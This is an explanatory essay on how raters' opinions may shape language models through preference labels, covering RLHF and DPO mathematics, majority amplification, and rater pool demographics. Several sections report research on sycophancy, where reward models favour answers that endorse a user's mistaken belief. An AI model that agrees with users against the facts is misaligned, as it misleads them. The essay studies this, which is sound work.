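# How the opinions of human raters enter language models through preference labels

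## How raters' opinions could enter a language model

Companies that build chat assistants start with a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, and then tune it on human judgements. They pay raters (also called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers in papers) to read two answers to the same message and mark the better one. Much of what raters judge has little to do with politics, such as whether code runs or a summary left something out. But some messages raise contested questions on which a rater may well have a view.

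Suppose a user types "Should the voting age go down to 16?" and gives no hint of an opinion. The model produces two polite answers of similar length that cover the usual arguments. One concludes that sixteen-year-olds should have the vote, and the other that eighteen is about right. The rater favours the lower age, finds little else to separate the answers, and marks the first one as better. The company stores the message, the two answers and the mark. The record has no field for the rater's reason, so it would look the same if the rater had chosen the first answer because it was better written.

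One such mark has almost no effect. Tens of thousands of marks from people who lean the same way might have more, and the model could end up favouring 16 even when nobody has told it what they think. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) make roughly this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they say that the social, cultural and political perspectives of the people giving feedback may significantly influence the model. Their case for more varied raters is philosophical, and they do not test the claim about influence.

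### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, and its account is still the easiest to follow step by step.

The starting point is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the voting-age question, it might continue with an op-ed, a forum quarrel or five more questions. It has no settled opinion in the human sense, but it does have an opinion distribution: the shares of its probability that fall on each option of a survey question. (For a group of people, the opinion distribution is the shares of their answers.)

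Next comes supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The same team later did the comparisons. Their opinions could therefore have entered the model before the comparisons began, which makes it harder to attribute a later shift to the comparisons.

Then the contractors ranked answers that the model had written, between four and nine for each prompt. Developers break such a ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers gives six pairs. Each pair yields a preference label, a record of which answer the rater judged better. The raters whose judgements go into a training dataset are its rater pool. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases.

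The developers fit a reward model to these labels, which gives each answer a single score predicting how raters would judge it. The difference between two answers' scores is the predicted log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Equal scores predict a 50% chance, and a one-point lead predicts about a 73% chance. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who the rater is, so the reward model can only learn something like the overall verdict of the pool of raters.

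In the last stage, the SFT model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model to get higher scores. This can lead the model to produce text that scores well but is poor, so developers add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A number called beta sets the size of the penalty. When beta is small, the model is penalized less for moving away, so optimization is stronger. The whole process, from labels through a reward model to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

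Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference labels without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Developers now often use several methods in sequence. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) study sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. With any method that uses preference labels, the mark from the voting-age case slightly raises the probability of answers that favour 16.

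### Imprinting and user-matching

Imprinting is a shift in a model's default opinions toward those of its rater pool, caused by the preference labels. It moves answers in the same direction for every user. User-matching is a tendency to favour answers that match the view a user states or implies, so answers vary between users. Researchers usually study user-matching under the name sycophancy, a wider term that also covers flattery and backing down when challenged.

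Suppose that before preference training, half of the model's answers favour 16, however the user asks the question. To illustrate the difference, the table uses invented numbers for the percentage of answers that favour 16 after training, depending on what the model learned from the labels.

| What the user writes | Imprinting only | User-matching only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 65 | 50 | 65 |
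| "I think 16-year-olds are ready to vote," then the question | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| "I think 16-year-olds are too easily swayed," then the question | 65 | 20 | 35 |

Imprinting appears as a shift in the answer to the bare question, and user-matching as the difference between the answers to the two loaded versions. A study that measures only one can miss the other. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked assistants for feedback on a text, first with no preference in the prompt and then with a line claiming that the user liked or disliked the text. They scored the change from the first answer. This is a sensible way to measure user-matching, but a lean that affects every version equally cancels out of the score.

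Even a bare question can reveal the user's opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts a stance as present when the framing or tone implies it. The question "Why are politicians so scared of letting 16-year-olds vote?" implies that the user wants a lower voting age without stating it. A model might also guess the user's opinion when the wording doesn't reveal it. If most people who brought up the voting age in its training data wanted it lowered, the model could assume that an anonymous user does too and answer to match, which from the outside would look just like imprinting.

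Self-agreement, a rater's tendency to favour answers that match the rater's own belief, could make a rater's choices produce imprinting. Shapira and colleagues use the term for one possible source of user-matching. A rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will prefer the answer that repeats it, so the label rewards agreement with the user even though the rater was only favouring his own belief. They also point out that a rater can side with the user without sharing the belief, because the agreeable answer feels kinder. The bias they analyse depends on the prompt and can favour opposite sides of a debate depending on who asks, whereas imprinting would favour the same side each time.

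Whether anyone can tell if raters in a given dataset favoured their own opinions or the user's depends a lot on who wrote the prompts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the messages themselves and chose between two responses at every turn, so the rater and the user were the same person. The researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. A worker who writes that sixteen-year-olds are ready to vote, and then picks the response that agrees, favours both her own opinion and the user's.

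Suppose 100 such workers, 80 of whom favour 16, each pick the answer they agree with. If they all state their views in the message, the rule "the answer that agrees with the user wins" fits all 100 labels, while "the answer in favour of 16 wins" fits only 80, so a reward model would do best to learn the first rule. If they all ask the bare question, the user-matching rule can't be applied, but the pro-16 rule still fits 80 labels. A real dataset would contain both kinds of message, so it could teach user-matching on some prompts and imprinting on others. If the pool were evenly split, the pro-16 rule would do no better than chance, leaving only user-matching to learn.

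Labels are more informative when the rater did not write the prompt, because the rater and the user can then hold different opinions. If the rater favours 16 and the user favours 18, the rater's choice shows which of the two opinions counted. Most of OpenAI's prompts for InstructGPT came from customers, and Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to do their best to infer what the user wanted. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from the prompt's own author produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compare Anthropic's data with Chatbot Arena, where real users of an open platform vote on the answers, and with Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries to study diverse values. They note that the measured preference depends on who is asked and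 what judgement the protocol asks for, as well as on the answers.

### Four links from rater to model

Imprinting that gives a model opinions unlike the public's needs four things to be true together:

1. The pool's opinions differ from the public's.
2. Raters reward agreement with their own opinions.
3. The answers they compare differ in opinion often enough to carry the signal.
4. Training turns that signal into opinions that generalize beyond the labelled questions.

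Surveys are the best way to measure the gap between the opinions of the rater pool and those of the public, ideally by asking raters the same questions that pollsters ask everybody else. Demographic tables are a fallback, since raters' ages and nationalities don't reveal their views on an issue such as the voting age. The gap also depends on which public is meant, because a pool can resemble one country's population and serve users in another. Hiring can create a gap by itself. OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes as a clear selection effect. Such a filter could skew the pool's opinions even if the applicants were a fair sample of the population.

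Showing that raters favor answers they agree with requires evidence about individual raters. The useful studies record a rater's beliefs separately from the labelling, then check which answer the rater picks when two answers of similar quality disagree. A conscientious rater may well choose the clearer answer despite disliking its conclusion, and instructions can encourage this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a view, or make one up on the spot from cues in the task. If those cues vary at random, the resulting errors should mostly cancel out over many labels, but errors from shared influences would not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the state raters are in while they work can shift the aggregate even when each of them labels independently, and a reward model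 may then learn the shift. Such a shift could be mistaken for shared political opinion.

A rater's politics can influence the label only if the two answers differ politically, which they don't if both favour 16 or both list the arguments without taking a side. Shapira and colleagues make the equivalent point formally for agreement with the user. They show that only "mixed pairs", with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, can create a gap in reward between the two types. Such pairs may well be scarce for political opinions. In the InstructGPT comparison data, requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts and open questions 12.4%, and presumably few of those open questions were about policy. The answers also came mostly from OpenAI's own SFT models, and a model that already leans one way will often produce two answers with the same lean.

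Audits of preference datasets can provide evidence about this link. Researchers score both answers in each pair for the opinion they express, count the pairs that differ, and check which side was preferred. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) includes such a count for a public DPO dataset, but it scores agreement with the user's stance. An audit for imprinting would have to score political lean instead. Even a lopsided result would not show why raters preferred one side. If the model happens to write better prose when it argues for 16, raters who care only about prose will also push it toward 16.

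Testing whether a learned opinion generalizes requires training experiments. A model trained to favour a voting age of 16 might answer questions about rent control as before, or it might have picked up a broader lean that affects its answers to questions no rater saw. To distinguish these outcomes, Liu and colleagues used questions from OpinionQA, a set drawn from Pew Research Center surveys, on which two demographic groups give different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, then tested the models separately on questions whose meaning the training data covered and on questions whose meaning it did not. Because the opinions came from survey majorities, the experiment can show how such labels affect a model's answers, but not whether real raters would have produced them.

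Two other kinds of study each span more than one link. Audits of reward models can detect a lean after the reward model has been trained on the labels but before the language model is optimized against it. Surveys can compare a language model's opinions before and after tuning. The hypothesis predicts a shift toward the rater pool's opinions, but other causes could produce the same shift. The contractors' example answers could have moved the model during SFT, and so could the company's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say they were also aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, because they wrote the guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The cleanest test would keep the starting model, prompts, answers and instructions fixed and change only who does the labelling.

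## What the mathematics of preference learning predicts

Simple algebra shows how much a modest lean among raters could change a model's answers if every step from rater to model worked as assumed. In the earlier voting-age question, A stands for answers that favour 16 and B for answers that favour 18.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the reward r(y), the reward model's score for answer y, into the probability that a rater prefers y to a rival y′:

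P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns log odds into a probability. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. If a prompt has only two possible answers and many labels, the best-fitting difference r(A) − r(B) is the log odds of the share of labels that favour A.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy, meaning the set of probabilities with which the model gives each answer. The best policy has the highest average reward after subtracting beta times the KL divergence from the starting model. This problem has an exact solution:

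policy(y) ∝ base(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here base(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and ∝ means "proportional to", because the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The starting model is usually the SFT model, although papers often write "base" or "reference" for it. DPO aims at the same solution. With two answers, the formula becomes a rule about odds:

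odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (odds of A in the labels)^(1/β)

### A pool that leans 70 to 30

Suppose a share q = 0.7 of raters hold view A and the rest hold view B. Each rater favours the answer he or she agrees with by log odds of b = 1, so b measures self-agreement. A rater who holds A then marks A as better 73.1% of the time, and a rater who holds B does so 26.9% of the time. The share of labels that favour A is

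q·σ(b) + (1 − q)·σ(−b) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 59.2%

which corresponds to log odds of 0.374. The lean is weaker in the labels than in the pool because the raters follow their opinions only part of the time. What training does with it depends on beta and on where the model started:

| Answers for A before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.2% | 97.7% |
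| 10% | 13.9% | 82.4% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 29.8% |

If the starting model is equally likely to express either view, training with a beta of 1 reproduces the split in the labels. A beta of 0.1 raises the label odds, about 1.45 to 1, to the tenth power, which gives odds of 42 to 1 against view B. The finished model then expresses that view in only 2.3% of its answers, although 30% of the raters hold it.

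Even much weaker self-agreement could matter. With b = 0.2, the labels favour A 52.0% of the time, a bias that an audit of a few hundred labels would probably miss. The policy still gives A 69% of the time at a beta of 0.1, and 99.97% of the time at 0.01.

The labels alone can't separate q from b. The share would also be 59.2% if every rater held A and favoured it by log odds of 0.374, if 59.2% of raters held A and everyone always picked their own side, or if nobody had an opinion and the answers for A were slightly better written. A reward model trained on any of these pools learns the same gap.

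### When the pool splits evenly

At q = 0.5 the label share is the average of σ(b) and σ(−b), which is exactly 50% however large b is. The reward gap is then zero, and the policy stays where it started at any beta. Even very strong rater opinions on a two-sided question would therefore not change the policy, as long as equal numbers of equally partisan raters were on each side.

User-matching does not cancel in this way. Suppose raters also favour the answer that matches the user's stated view, by log odds of 1 on top of their self-agreement. When the user favours 16, a rater who holds A now prefers A by log odds of 2, while a rater who holds B is torn and chooses at random. The table gives the results for a model that started out even:

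| Pool | What the user writes | Labels for A | Answers for A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | The question alone | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 50–50 | A view in favour of 16 | 69.0% | 99.97% |
| 50–50 | A view in favour of 18 | 31.0% | 0.03% |
| 70–30 | The question alone | 59.2% | 97.7% |
| 70–30 | A view in favour of 16 | 76.7% | over 99.9% |
| 70–30 | A view in favour of 18 | 38.6% | 0.9% |

With the 70–30 pool, a user's stated view almost completely determines the answer, so prompts that include an opinion would show hardly any of the imprinting that appears when the question is asked without one.

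### Majority amplification and preference collapse

The odds rule is a general result. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if raters prefer an answer y with probability p, the optimal policy gives it with probability proportional to base(y) · p^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, an 80–20 split at a β of 0.1 becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%.

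Slocum and colleagues fault the KL penalty for tying together two incentives, one for answers the starting model was likely to give and one for variety. A developer who lowers beta to let the model move further from its starting point therefore also weakens the incentive for variety. They propose weighting the two separately. With the weight on variety at 1, the policy reproduces the split in the labels, apart from any influence of the starting model. In the worked example, that would mean 59.2% for A, still below the raters' own 70%. In practice, they found that quality fell at settings this high and that intermediate settings gave the best results.

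Amplifying a majority is sometimes right. If five raters check a sum and one makes a mistake, the developer wants a model that always gives the other four's answer. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% for their own training data and note that much of it may be random error. But the formula works the same way when raters disagree about the voting age, and there is no reason to think that the age favored in 59% of labels is the correct one.

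Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined the term "preference collapse" for cases where the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, even a 51–49 split among raters leads to collapse, because the policy with the highest average reward always gives the answer with the slightly higher reward. With the penalty, they emphasize a different cause, a starting model that already favors one answer. When the penalty's weight, beta, is 1, the policy matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model was equally likely to give either answer. An answer that the starting model almost never gives stays rare even if most raters preferred it.

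In the bottom row of the first table, for example, most labels favour A, but at a beta of 1 the trained model gives A only 1.4% of the time. Both groups of researchers fault the KL penalty, but the collapses they describe can have opposite effects on imprinting. Slocum and colleagues describe a collapse toward the majority view among raters, which strengthens imprinting. Xiao and colleagues stress a case in which the starting model's preference can survive even though most raters disagree with it, which weakens imprinting.

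The researchers looked for lopsided preferences in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, which they trained on a public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each prompt, they generated two responses and compared the relative probability of the two under the starting model with the reward model's preference between them. The starting model's relative probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. The researchers then measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero would be a perfect match. After standard RLHF, the divergence was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. Their alternative method, which rewards variety among answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model, reduced these to 1.57 and 0.68.

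It's unclear how much of this carries over to opinions. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length causes much of the lopsidedness, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model works with), so a longer text is usually far less probable. Two essays on the voting age could differ a millionfold in probability even if the model argued for a voting age of 16 exactly half the time. To find out whether a starting model is lopsided in opinion, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all the answers on each side.

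### Minorities, compromises and strong feelings

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take the side of the outvoted group. They begin by writing the pooled preference as an average over groups of raters, weighted by each group's share, as in the 59.2% calculation. From this they derive what they call an impossibility result. It concerns the alignment gap, which is how much a group loses, by its own standards, when it has to use the model trained on everyone's labels instead of one trained for that group. They prove that this gap can't fall below a bound proportional to

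ε · (1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the pool and ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of the other groups. In the worked example ε is the same for both camps, so the bound is proportional to 0.3 for the raters who hold A and 0.7 for those who hold B.

One model obviously can't be ideal for two groups who want opposite things. The useful result is the link between a group's loss and its share. The direction of that link is safer to rely on than its exact form, because the proof assumes a reward that is linear in the features of an answer, and the proof sketch squares a quantity that appears unsquared in the final bound.

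Their experiments used simulated raters. In the first, a sentiment classifier and a length rule supplied the labels, 80% of which rewarded positive film reviews and 20% short ones. A GPT-2 model trained on the pooled labels wrote very positive reviews but did not learn to keep them short, even though the two preferences were compatible. Their remedy, MaxMin, fits a separate reward model to each group and keeps improving the policy for whichever group is worst off. It produced reviews that were both positive and short, but no single answer can satisfy both groups when one wants 16 and the other wants 18.

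In a larger test, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups:

| Majority to minority | Reward model accuracy, majority | Reward model accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices came between the 1:1 and 2:1 ratios. At 2:1 it already predicted those choices slightly less accurately than chance. The algebra predicts an early drop like this. Once A has the higher reward, the reward model always ranks A first, so in the worked example it would agree with 73.1% of the labels from raters who hold A and 26.9% of those from raters who hold B. It agreed with the simulated minority more often than that, presumably because the two groups agreed about some of the answers.

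With more than two answers, a reward model can score the majority's favourite below another answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was. It proves that a reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another from the set. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can represent any scores.

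To see how this could affect opinions, add a third answer that sets out both sides without choosing. Suppose 55% of raters rank the answers 16, balanced, 18. Another 25% rank them 18, balanced, 16, and the remaining 20% put the balanced answer first, then 18, then 16. If raters always follow their rankings, the invented pool produces these results:

| Answer | Beats 16 | Beats balanced | Beats 18 | Average |
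|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of 16 | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Balanced | 45% | – | 75% | 60% |
| In favour of 18 | 45% | 25% | – | 35% |

A majority prefers the answer for 16 to each of the others, but the balanced answer gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. If the policy starts with equal probability on each answer and beta is 0.1, it ends up giving the balanced answer about 80% of the time. If the SFT model had never written a balanced answer, the answer for 16 would have received the highest reward. The opinion the model learns therefore depends on which answers the raters compare as well as on who the raters are.

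Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Of every hundred raters, 55 support 16. If 20 of those 55 falsely marked 18 as better than the balanced answer, the balanced answer's average would fall to 50% and 16 would come first. A rater would have to understand the pipeline fairly well to try this, but the dataset would then contain opinions that the raters don't hold.

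A comparison also records little about how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The information is a slight nuisance to them, but it may determine whether a low-income student can afford college. Ranking answers by Borda count would leave the information out, even though including it gives the higher average benefit. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. However, they don't think the strongest preferences should always prevail, because giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

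Their proposed remedy starts by detecting hidden context with reward models that output a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where labels conflict. On Anthropic's data, one version attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained only on helpfulness labels, and 23% when trained only on harmlessness labels. When trained on both sets, it attributed 47%, although it was not given the criterion each rater had used. The same technique might flag questions on which raters split by opinion, but it wouldn't identify who held which view.

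### From sycophancy to imprinting

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general theorem about how preference training makes a trait more or less common. They score each answer with a function g. In their application, g is 1 if the answer endorses a false belief that the user's message conveys, and 0 otherwise. The change in the average of g is exactly

average g after − average g before = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

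The covariance is taken over answers from the starting model, and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the same answers. So a trait becomes more common when the answers that have it also tend to have a large e^(r/β). Their paper uses e^(βr) because its beta is the inverse of the one in the formulas above, so a large beta there means strong optimization.

For a trait that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the share of starting answers with the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over answers with and without it. In the worked example with p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, p(1 − p) is 0.25, m₁ is 42.1, m₀ is 1 and Z is 21.55. A therefore rises by 47.7 percentage points, from 50% to 97.7%, as before.

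Under weak optimization (a large beta as defined above), the direction of the change depends only on the mean reward gap, the difference between the average reward of answers with the trait and those without it. Under strong optimization, the best few answers can matter more than the average, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this reverses the result. For illustration, suppose every answer for A has a reward of 1, while 99% of the answers for B have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. If the model starts with an even split between A and B, a beta of 1 raises the share of answers for A to about 70%. At a beta of 0.1, that share falls almost to zero, because the few excellent answers for B take nearly all the probability. A pool of raters that mildly prefers A could therefore end up with a model that argues for B, if the model occasionally produces excellent arguments for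 B before training.

The mean reward gap comes from the labels on mixed pairs, which contain one answer with the trait and one without. Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic as the average, over these pairs, of the log odds that a rater prefers the answer with the trait. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters exactly, this statistic equals the mean reward gap. In the worked example, both are 0.374.

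The average log odds can point in the opposite direction from a simple count of wins. Suppose 95% of the answers for A beat answers for B 60% of the time, but the other 5% contain a serious error and win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Answers for A still win 57% of the comparisons overall, but their average log odds of winning is −0.075, so training would push the model slightly toward B. An audit that only counted wins in the preference dataset would wrongly predict a push toward A.

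When there are more than two answers, the preferences of a pool with mixed opinions usually don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For this case, Shapira and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, which holds only if the statistic is large enough relative to the reward model's errors. If all preference probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 0.374 guarantees a gap in favour of A only if the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 3.4 percentage points on average. With larger errors, the gap may still favour A, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

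None of this yet describes imprinting, because the bias that Shapira and colleagues analyse follows the user's view and is, in their words, "not a global tilt toward any particular side of a debate". To describe imprinting, their setup needs three changes:

- The function g has to record whether an answer takes side A, whatever the user thinks. The covariance theorem holds for any bounded g, so a balanced answer could even score one half.
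- The prompts have to be bare questions, where their analysis of sycophancy uses prompts that convey a false belief. On the voting age there is often no false belief to correct.
- The mixed-pair statistic has to favour the same side on average across those prompts. Self-agreement can supply this only if the pool leans. For small b the statistic is roughly (2q − 1)b, which is zero for an evenly split pool.

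The proofs still hold with these substitutions because the only property of agreement they use is that it divides the answers into two groups. The theorem then gives the conditions under which a lean in the labels would change a model's opinions. It does not establish whether real labels have such a lean.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy. They took factual questions with a user's mistaken suggestion attached, generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. They then generated several answers to each prompt with another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and less common on the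 rest, as the theory predicts. They used different instructions to produce the endorsing and correcting answers, so some of the difference in reward may reflect tone. Repeating the experiment with answers for 16 and 18 to a question with no suggestion attached would directly test the imprinting version.

Their remedy also applies here. They subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer with the trait, just large enough to keep the trait from becoming more common. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.374 for every answer that favours 16. A developer would need a reliable way to detect which side an answer takes, and would have to accept preserving the starting model's balance of opinion.

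### What the formulas idealize

A beta of 0.1 gives 97.7% only when rewards are measured in log odds. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling beta, and published values of beta can't be compared without knowing the scale of the rewards.

The theorems assume unlimited data. Telling a 59.2% lean from an even split takes roughly 110 labels on mixed pairs, and a real dataset may have far fewer about any one political question. With ten labels from the 70–30 pool, B would come out ahead by chance about 18% of the time, and strong optimization would amplify that result as it would a real lean. Across many questions, these errors would go in different directions and obscure the pool's opinion rather than transmit it. Developers also often constrain the reward model to keep it from memorizing noise, which tends to shrink small gaps.

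The formulas also assume an unrestricted reward, in which every answer can have whatever score fits the labels best. A real reward model is a neural network that has to score millions of different texts with the same parameters. If it has learned to recognize clear prose and correct code but represents political lean poorly, it will be unable to distinguish much of the raters' preference for answers they agree with from noise. But the shared parameters could also spread a lean to questions that no rater saw. The formulas treat every prompt separately, so they can't predict which will happen.

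The last idealization is full optimization. The closed-form policy is where training would end if a flexible enough model were trained to the optimum, but developers often stop well short of that. Xiao and colleagues conclude that early stopping reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the target stays the same. In the worked example at a beta of 0.1, a run that covers half the distance to the optimum in log odds ends with A at 87%, as does a full run on a reward model that has learned only half of the gap. If both happen, A ends at about 72%. Experiments that vary the mix of opinions in the training data can measure how much of the predicted amplification occurs in practice.

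## Who the raters are and whether their opinions affect their labels

OpenAI sent a voluntary, anonymous survey to the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, and 19 of about 40 replied. Ouyang and colleagues report that roughly three quarters of the respondents were under 35 and almost nine in ten had a degree (52.6% undergraduate, 36.8% master's). By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries had 5% each. Those percentages fit a group of 18, with four people from each of the first two countries, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics, so they don't show whether the respondents favoured, for example, a voting age of 16.

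OpenAI's hiring tests also asked applicants to flag sensitive text, including political content, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags. People on the left and right might well flag different remarks. OpenAI couldn't hire by demographic group for legal reasons, so it asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

OpenAI's raters changed between projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the people who compared summaries for an earlier system. The 21 who answered a survey were more likely to be White and American than the raters for the later system. So an opinion that one OpenAI model picked up from its raters may not appear in the next.

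### Small groups do most of the labelling

Most of Anthropic's preference data in 2022 came from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The company began with workers who held the site's "master" qualification and found that about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. It vetted these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter them by whether they agreed with its researchers. When it later checked, its researchers and the workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

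*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 US crowdworkers, 307 from MTurk and 17 from the freelance site Upwork, who tried to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models. About 50 of them made about 80% of the attempts. A demographic survey received 115 replies, but because Anthropic collected the data anonymously, it couldn't connect workers' backgrounds with their attempts.

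A headcount can therefore overstate how many people's opinions a dataset contains, and with so few people, a pool can lean to one side by chance. If 20 people drawn at random from an evenly divided public did all the labelling, they would split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time. With 40 people, a split of 70–30 or more would happen less than 2% of the time. People's political opinions tend to be correlated, so 14 left-leaning raters out of 20 could tilt the labels on many questions in the same direction, whereas chance leans on unrelated questions would go in different directions.

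*Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) reports the political views of about 600 US MTurk workers. About 47% called their views more Democratic, while 22.5% chose the Republican Party. A wall along the southern US border was opposed by 52.3% and favoured by 36.5%. Most workers (80%) favoured stronger environmental regulation to prevent climate change, and 11.3% opposed it.

Excluding workers who took neither side, the split was 59–41 against the wall and 88–12 for regulation. Suppose workers like these labelled answers with the self-agreement assumed in the earlier calculations (b = 1). A model that started out evenly split and was trained at a beta of 0.1 would then oppose the wall in about 84% of its answers and favour regulation in more than 99.9%. Those opinions would not necessarily differ from the public's, since most of the public may also want climate regulation.

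### Broader pools and AI-generated labels

PRISM is a research dataset with a deliberately broad pool of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, including samples that match the census in the UK and the US. The participants scored models' answers and described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed these descriptions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Participants disagreed about safety guardrails, which some described as political correctness or censorship. A rater who thinks of a refusal as censorship may well mark it down, and researchers who ask only which party raters support could easily miss that opinion about AI.

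González Barman and colleagues argue that raters who take clear and differing positions can produce balanced output even if no individual rater is balanced. The algebra supports this for a two-sided question, but only if the two sides are equal in number and favor their own views equally strongly. Recruiting in 75 countries, as PRISM did, doesn't guarantee either condition on any particular issue. PRISM's participants also all speak English and do paid work online, so even this pool leaves out many people.

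It's hard to know how closely the rater pools behind current commercial models resemble any of these. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, with little transparency about the process. The figures above for OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2020 to 2022, and either company could have replaced all its raters since then.

Some labels now come from models instead of people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give the example of Constitutional AI, a method used by one major provider, in which a model judges answers against a short written list of principles. One principle is to choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience. Ghafouri and colleagues note that language models increasingly replace human evaluators, but think human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Neither paper reports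 what share of labels models now produce.

Using AI labels would change the imprinting hypothesis but not rule it out. The judging model also expresses opinions, some of which may come from raters who labelled its training data, and someone has to write the principles it judges by. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one step towards a participatory version of Constitutional AI, and it included only US citizens.

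### Whether groups of raters prefer different answers

Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of how much a typical comparison leaves to personal opinion. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every comparison had been like the voting-age example, with a pool that leans 70–30 and no other difference between the answers, two random raters would have agreed only about 52% of the time. Most pairs of answers presumably differed in some way that most raters cared about, such as whether they followed the instruction.

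We can't learn much about political pairs from the 73% agreement rate, because there were so few of them. The contractors marked 7.7% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for moral judgement. Raters could have followed their politics on all of those prompts without changing the agreement rate much. Like-minded raters would also agree often even if their opinions affected their labels.

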